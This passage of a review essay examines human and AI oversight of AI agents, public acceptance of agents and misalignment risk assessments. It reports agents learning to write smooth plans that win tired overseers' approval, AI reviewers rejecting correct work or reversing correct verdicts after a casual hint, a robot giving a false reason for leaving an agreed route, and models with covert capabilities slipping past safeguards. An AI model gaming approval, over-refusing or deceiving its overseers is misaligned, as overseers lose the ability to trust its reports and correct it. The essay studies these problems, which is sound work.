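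Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare case when they have to step in. Someone overseeing an agent has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong, approve a stream of requests, and judge work they no longer do themselves. Mitchell and colleagues expect attention to lapse first ("approval fatigue") and expertise to fade over time.

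Training an agent on overseers' approvals could create a feedback loop. Suppose a tired overseer approves any plan that reads smoothly, and the developer counts those approvals as successes when training the next version. The agent will learn to write smooth plans, which are easier to approve without thinking, and approval will become an even worse guide to quality. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as developers reward approval instead of correct work.

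The argument's claims differ widely in how much evidence supports them. There is good evidence that people oversee agents poorly with present interfaces. The claim that their attention fades during a session is plausible, and fits both the interviews with daily users and older research on factory inspectors. The claim that overseeing agents erodes skill over months or years rests mostly on related cases. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of deskilling under other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of feeling distant from the code they review, and initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this evidence comes from tracking how many errors overseers of agents catch over time.

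The trace studies can't fill this gap because each session lasted about an hour. If anything, they suggest that people can oversee badly without having lost any skill. The aquarium users missed the agent's guesses the first time they used Magentic-UI, and people don't lose the ability to compare ticket prices. Better displays might help these users, but someone who has forgotten how to read the code needs practice.

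Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools are necessary but not enough, because overseers need attention and judgement to use explanations, and long use of agents weakens both. They therefore propose changing the work as well as the interface. Overseers would regularly do the task without AI, rotate between jobs, take enforced breaks and record their own view before seeing the agent's. Nobody would approve an action if they stood to benefit from its approval. Most of these proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them on people overseeing agents.

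Employers could also test the argument itself with one of the proposals, by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the overseer catches. If an overseer saw five planted errors a week, two sixteen-week periods a year apart would contain 80 each, enough for about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. A comparison group that kept doing part of the work by hand would help show whether the fall came from lost practice or from people learning that the agent was usually right. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against the people they were meant to help.

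### Letting another model check

A second language model can read the whole trace without the boredom a person might feel. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models as reviewers of an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each request had several criteria, such as a low price and good service, and the recommendation either met all of them or broke exactly one. The researchers always showed the models customer reviews that revealed any violation, and varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation.

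| Account shown to the reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| Check of every criterion | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| The same, plus a claim to have re-checked one criterion | 100% | 60% | 70% |

Unlike people, the models weren't misled by a process that looked thorough. They caught nearly every error, even when the account contained a false claim that the assistant had verified the criterion it broke. But the longer accounts made them reject more good work. In signal-detection terms, their response bias shifted towards rejection, with little change in sensitivity.

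Some of these wrongful rejections occurred because the customer reviews in these conditions didn't name the restaurant they described. With the most elaborate accounts, adding the name to each review cut wrongful rejections by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models. Those models still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer, apparently because they treated anything the reviews didn't confirm as false. The other two models, both versions of Claude, showed no statistically clear change, though they rejected about a quarter of correct recommendations even without an account.

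Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. Chen and colleagues calculate that in 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, replacing no account with a detailed one would catch seven more errors but reject 105 more right answers. To justify that, a missed error would have to do 15 times as much harm as a needless rejection. If only 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the same rates would mean about 200 more needless rejections and less than one more error caught, so a missed error would have to do about 285 times as much harm. A person would then have to sort through the rejected work, which is the job the AI reviewer was supposed to take over. Filtering by the reviewer's confidence wouldn't always help, because the model with the most wrongful rejections was about as confident in those (94.4 out of 100) as in the right answers it accepted (94.9).

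AI reviewers can also defer to people. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), reviewers could run code and inspect the files an agent had worked on. They still reversed about one in ten of their correct verdicts when someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work casually remarked that the agent might have failed. In 75% of the cases where a hint led Claude Opus 4.6 to change a correct verdict to a wrong one, the model had already written down the correct conclusion. Overseers who ask an AI reviewer for a second opinion should therefore not tell it what they think.

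*Reasoning Jury* (2026), from Amazon, reports that a group of open-weight models that discussed their verdicts was significantly better at finding flaws in reasoning than single leading models, at 8% to 16% of the cost. But none of these studies tested whether a person with an AI reviewer catches more of an agent's errors than a person alone.

The errors in the aquarium task suggest how a person and an AI reviewer might divide the work. The reviewer could search every page the agent opened and report that none listed the youth price. It couldn't tell from the trace whether the family lived in Washington State, but the family could answer that immediately if the reviewer asked.

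## Do self-explanation and safety count as much as capability when people accept an agent?

Many people who let an agent book travel or answer email for them will never read its trace, so they oversee it mainly by deciding whether to use it. Acceptance means that people use an agent or approve of it, while acceptability means that they have good reason to. A charming shopping agent could gain acceptance from millions of users while overpaying on every order, and a more careful one could be acceptable but fail because nobody had heard of it. Surveys and sales figures measure acceptance, but judging acceptability requires evidence about the agent itself.

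### Trustworthy or useful

Much of the research on acceptance draws on a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, in which we trust others according to how we rate their ability, benevolence and integrity. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) applies the model to robots, linking ability to what a robot does, benevolence to why it does it and integrity to how. A shopping agent would show ability by finding low prices, benevolence by ignoring sellers who pay its developer, and integrity by marking an estimated price as an estimate.

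*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) describes the Technology Acceptance Model, according to which people adopt a technology if they expect it to be useful and easy to use. The model concerns adoption rather than trust. People may therefore use an agent because it saves them an hour a day, even if they don't much trust it.

Self-explanation fits into both models because it can be evidence of integrity and can make an agent easier to understand. Neither model treats safety as a separate factor. A robot that hits someone because its sensors are poor lacks ability, while the virtual guide that knowingly led students towards an explosive to save time lacked benevolence. In the adoption model, danger counts against an agent, but enough usefulness could outweigh it.

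### What the pooled studies show

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled the results of many studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* and found that trust was more strongly associated with a robot's performance than with the characteristics of the person or the surroundings. Kaplan, Kessler and Brill later pooled 65 articles on trust in AI. Reliability predicted trust, but so did human-like looks or behaviour, and some predictors had no bearing on performance. They suggest that designers could use the findings to raise or lower trust as needed. A designer who raised trust with a friendly face would increase acceptance without changing acceptability.

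Human-likeness can also backfire. Papagni and colleagues describe the reaction to Google Duplex, a voice assistant that booked appointments by telephone and filled its pauses with "um" and "ah". Duplex was impressively capable, but critics objected that people might not know they were talking to a machine. Their complaint concerned its honesty and Google's intentions.

Li and colleagues studied acceptance more directly by combining 287 comparisons from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. Each compared people's responses to an AI and to a person doing the same task. On average, people favoured the human by 0.15 standard deviations. The table shows how much some features changed this gap after adjusting for the others.

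| Feature of the AI or its task | Effect on acceptance (standard deviations) | Comparisons with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| People see the AI as more capable than a person | +0.475 | 21 |
| Users know what data it uses | +0.143 (p = 0.06) | 76 |
| Users know how it works | −0.255 (not significant) | 7 |
| Its results are reliable | −0.078 (not significant) | 78 |
| It acts instead of advising | −0.335 | 153 |
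| It looks or talks like a person | −0.376 | 18 |
| The task involves sensitive personal data | −0.228 | 44 |
| The result affects people other than the user | −0.061 (not significant) | 33 |

Capability has the largest effect, which more than outweighs people's reluctance to accept an AI that acts on its own. There is much less evidence on explanation. The estimate for knowing how the AI works is based on only seven comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.62 to +0.11. The effect could be a small benefit or a considerable harm, but it is unlikely to be a benefit as large as capability's.

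The two estimates also don't compare equal amounts of capability and transparency. "More capable than a person" is a high bar, while an AI could count as transparent with a fairly poor explanation. A very good explanation might have a larger effect. It is also odd that reliability made no clear difference, given what Kaplan and colleagues found. Li and colleagues had been unsure what effect to expect, because people may think a consistent AI makes the same mistake every time.

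### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

People may want explanations but still give them up for something they want more. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested this in seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. An AI is "interpretable" here if people can know and understand how it reaches its decision.

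In the first study, 170 people read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half of the participants read about an AI that made the decision and half about one that only recommended it, and the median was 4 in both groups. Li and colleagues' results suggest that people are warier of an AI that acts, but they apparently don't think it more important that such an AI be explainable.

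Representative samples of Americans and Britons wanted explanations to a similar degree, with average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. In another study, 84 people read different versions of the same five decisions, such as who gets a vaccine. They rated explanations 0.85 points more important when the stakes were high and 0.49 points more important when the resource was scarce.

Another 261 people rated how important explanations were for AIs that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The average rating fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and never dropped below 3.72. Yet an AI with 90% accuracy makes a quarter as many mistakes as one with 60%. If people wanted explanations mainly to catch mistakes, their ratings should have fallen further. They may care about fairness or control, or they may call explanations important because saying so takes no effort.

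Nussberger and colleagues then asked participants to trade explainability against accuracy. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Zero was the midpoint, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. High stakes and scarcity had made explanations seem more important before the trade-off was introduced, but now they moved people further towards accuracy.

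These results conflict less than they appear to. When a decision matters more, people want it to be both right and explained, but if they can't have both, they lean slightly towards having it right. Both averages lie about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so if the answers followed a bell curve, about 40% would favour explainability. The effect of stakes was also tiny when each person saw only one version of the decisions.

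The slider may have led people to favor accuracy. One end of the scale was an AI that was "not at all accurate", which would be useless however well it explained itself. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more appealing. A choice between an AI that is 95% accurate and one that is 92% accurate but explains itself clearly would be closer to what a buyer faces.

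Citizens' juries, whose members weigh the arguments before they decide, favoured accuracy over explanations in healthcare. Outside healthcare, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more, partly because an explanation can expose bias and help people improve their future prospects. For example, someone who learns why an AI rejected their job application may do better next time, even if the rejection was correct.

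### Does an explanation have to cost accuracy?

The slider also implies a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, usually on the grounds that the most accurate models combine hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replies that a simple model can often match a complex one on data organised into meaningful categories, such as age or number of previous arrests. People can also see and correct the simple model's errors more easily. Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one, because the two may disagree, which would make the explanation false.

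This reply works best for classifiers that use a few well-chosen facts. It applies less well to an agent that reads web pages and writes code, because nobody has a short list of rules that does the same job. For such agents, the practical choice is usually how much explanation to add to an opaque model. More explanation takes more reading and computing time, and sometimes requires restrictions on training.

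People can also exaggerate how opaque a system is. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccine allocation scheme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that somebody had written by hand.

When accuracy and explainability really do trade off, acceptability depends on how many errors remain after the overseer has checked. Suppose a hospital can buy an opaque system that is right in 95 cases out of 100 or an explainable one that is right in 90. If doctors can't catch any of the opaque system's errors, five remain. The explainable system makes ten errors, so its explanations have to help doctors catch more than half of them. Users of Magentic-UI caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%. At that rate, 4.6 of the ten errors would remain, and this small advantage would disappear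 if doctors also rejected one correct diagnosis. If the explainable system were right in 93 cases, doctors would have to catch only three of its seven errors to leave fewer than five.

Explanations may even lead people to make fewer good decisions. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) examines this at a large multinational fashion company. This could happen if people who can follow a model's reasoning feel able to overrule it, including when it is right.

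Explanation is still useful because a record of past errors covers only the conditions in which someone collected it. Nussberger and colleagues compare an accurate but unexplained AI to a drug that works for unknown reasons and turns out to be dangerous when combined with another. If a hospital knows that its system relies on a particular scanner, it can retest the system when the scanner changes.

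### A robot that leaves the planned route

Kox and colleagues tested whether an explanation can make up for failure. Their 82 participants, mostly students, went on a simulated military mission in which a four-legged robot led them to a supply drop. They were shown a planned route that crossed a river by bridge and told to follow it exactly because the helicopter pilot was expecting them to take it. The robot kept to the route in a training mission, but in the main mission it left the route before the river came into view.

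The robot gave half of the participants regular updates and explained the turn to them: "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." It said nothing to the others. At the riverbank, half of each group learned that the shortcut had saved two minutes, and the rest learned that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points.

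| Difference in trustworthiness | Just after the turn | Just before the outcome | After the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained versus silent | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Success versus failure | Outcome not yet known | Outcome not yet known | 1.6 |

The explanation stopped trust from falling when the robot left the route. By the end, however, success affected trust twice as much as explanation did. A robot that succeeded without explaining itself scored 0.8 points higher than one that explained itself and failed, although with about 20 people in each group this difference wasn't statistically significant. Failure reduced trust about as much whether or not the robot had explained itself, though Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to lessen the drop. People who had heard the explanation ended with more trust only because they had more before the failure.

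These results suggest that capability counts for more than explanation, but that explanation also counts. An explanation offset about half the effect of a failed mission, which could not happen if explanation only broke ties between equally capable agents. The slider results fit this summary too.

The failed missions are more troubling for an overseer. The river had not fully dried up, so the reason the robot confidently gave for breaking the agreed plan was false, yet participants still trusted it more than the silent robot. The explanation could have helped someone with the power to stop the robot, because it identified the one fact worth checking. But participants couldn't see the river when the robot turned, and the mission required them to stay close to the robot. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can preserve trust in a mistaken robot, but not whether it could help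 anyone correct the mistake.

Only the talking robot had a voice, but Kox and colleagues doubt that this difference explains the result, because the two robots received similar ratings in training, when both kept to the plan.

### Can capability make up for danger?

Suppose one agent pays 80 bills out of 100 correctly and leaves the rest to its user. Another pays 99 correctly, but once in 1,000 runs it empties the account. If people weigh all of an agent's qualities together, a large enough gain in capability will always make up for the danger. If they treat safety as a threshold, they will rule out the second agent and compare only the agents that remain on capability.

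Neither Li and colleagues nor Nussberger and colleagues tested this. Li and colleagues' analysis adds up separate effects, which assumes that capability can compensate for anything else. In the table, superior capability more than outweighs reluctance to share sensitive data, but the result would be the same even if some users refused to share such data on any terms, because averages hide these refusals. For example, if half of an agent's potential users would never connect their bank account and the other half would do so for a small benefit, the average would show moderate reluctance even though no user felt that way.

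Capability and safety are also hard to separate in these studies. Nussberger and colleagues define an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes. When an AI allocates vaccines during an epidemic, its mistakes cause the harm. People who moved the slider towards accuracy when the stakes were high may therefore have been asking for safety.

So there is little evidence that people in general treat safety as a threshold. It is easier to defend the claim that they should. A user can recover if an agent fails to pay a bill, but perhaps not if it empties their account, and the people an agent could hurt often gain nothing from its capability. The European rule that overseers must be able to stop high-risk systems safely is consistent with this claim, since it makes no explicit exception for systems that perform well.

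### When people can't judge performance

Explanation might matter most to people who can't tell whether an agent is doing well. Papagni and colleagues expect something similar because they distinguish trust from confidence. A user who has seen an agent perform consistently becomes confident in it and no longer stops to decide whether to rely on it. A user who hasn't seen such a record has to decide, probably using only the cues behind swift trust. Papagni and colleagues therefore expect explanations to matter most at first contact and after unexpected behaviour, and expect users of a reliable agent seldom to ask how it works.

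The experiment with the supply drop partly supports this. The robot's updates made no difference to trust while it followed the planned route, but a large difference as soon as it left that route. The gap in trust then shrank from 1.2 to 0.8 as people learned more. But it had begun to shrink before they knew the outcome, so part of the change may have come with time. Participants had also seen the plan in advance, and their ratings in training can't show what happens when someone meets an unfamiliar agent without preparation.

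Medicine seems to be a counterexample. Most patients can't judge a diagnosis, yet the citizens' juries put accuracy first in medical cases. Perhaps jurors assumed that doctors and regulators had tested the system, and so saw no need to judge it themselves. If so, explanation matters most where neither the user nor anyone the user trusts can measure performance, as when an agent does a new kind of task for a single household. But that user often couldn't check the explanation either.

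### What people say and what they do

Nussberger and colleagues measured attitudes because few people had yet been able to choose between more and less explainable AI. In Li and colleagues' main analysis, measures of behaviour were 0.266 standard deviations less favourable to AI than measures of attitude. The unadjusted averages hardly differed, so this result depends on the other factors the analysis adjusted for.

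By 2026, people could choose to use personal agents, which act through their users' own accounts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026). OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, can send email and make purchases. The company opened them in December to subscribers who pay $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune, December 2026).

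People opened ten million Muse accounts in six weeks, so many people will try an agent before anyone has settled how well it can explain itself. They weren't choosing between Muse and an equally capable agent that explained itself better, so we can't infer from their choice how much they care about explanation. The figure also counts all accounts alike, although someone who asks an agent for a weekend forecast has accepted much less than someone who lets it spend money. Fewer than 3% of the about 380 million people in the two countries had signed up, and these early users are probably more at ease with new technology than the rest.

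Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. At that pace, the average reluctance of 0.15 standard deviations would take seven or eight years to disappear. But most of the studies they pooled were about systems that can do much less than a personal agent.

### When growing capability weakens the case

A more capable agent is more useful and can also do more harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills to do serious harm without anyone noticing. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

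Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

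It matters why a risk is low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is the product of these, 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the next model is no better aligned and has the same safeguards, but has a 20% chance of being able to carry out the plan, the risk rises to 1%, or one in 100, though users would notice only that the model had become better at their tasks.

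Capabilities have kept growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI speeding up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

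None of this shows that the newer models are dangerous, since Anthropic may have improved their alignment and its safeguards at the same time. But anyone who accepted the July models because their capabilities were limited would need new evidence about alignment and safeguards before accepting a stronger model. The added capability would also make users more eager to proceed without that evidence.
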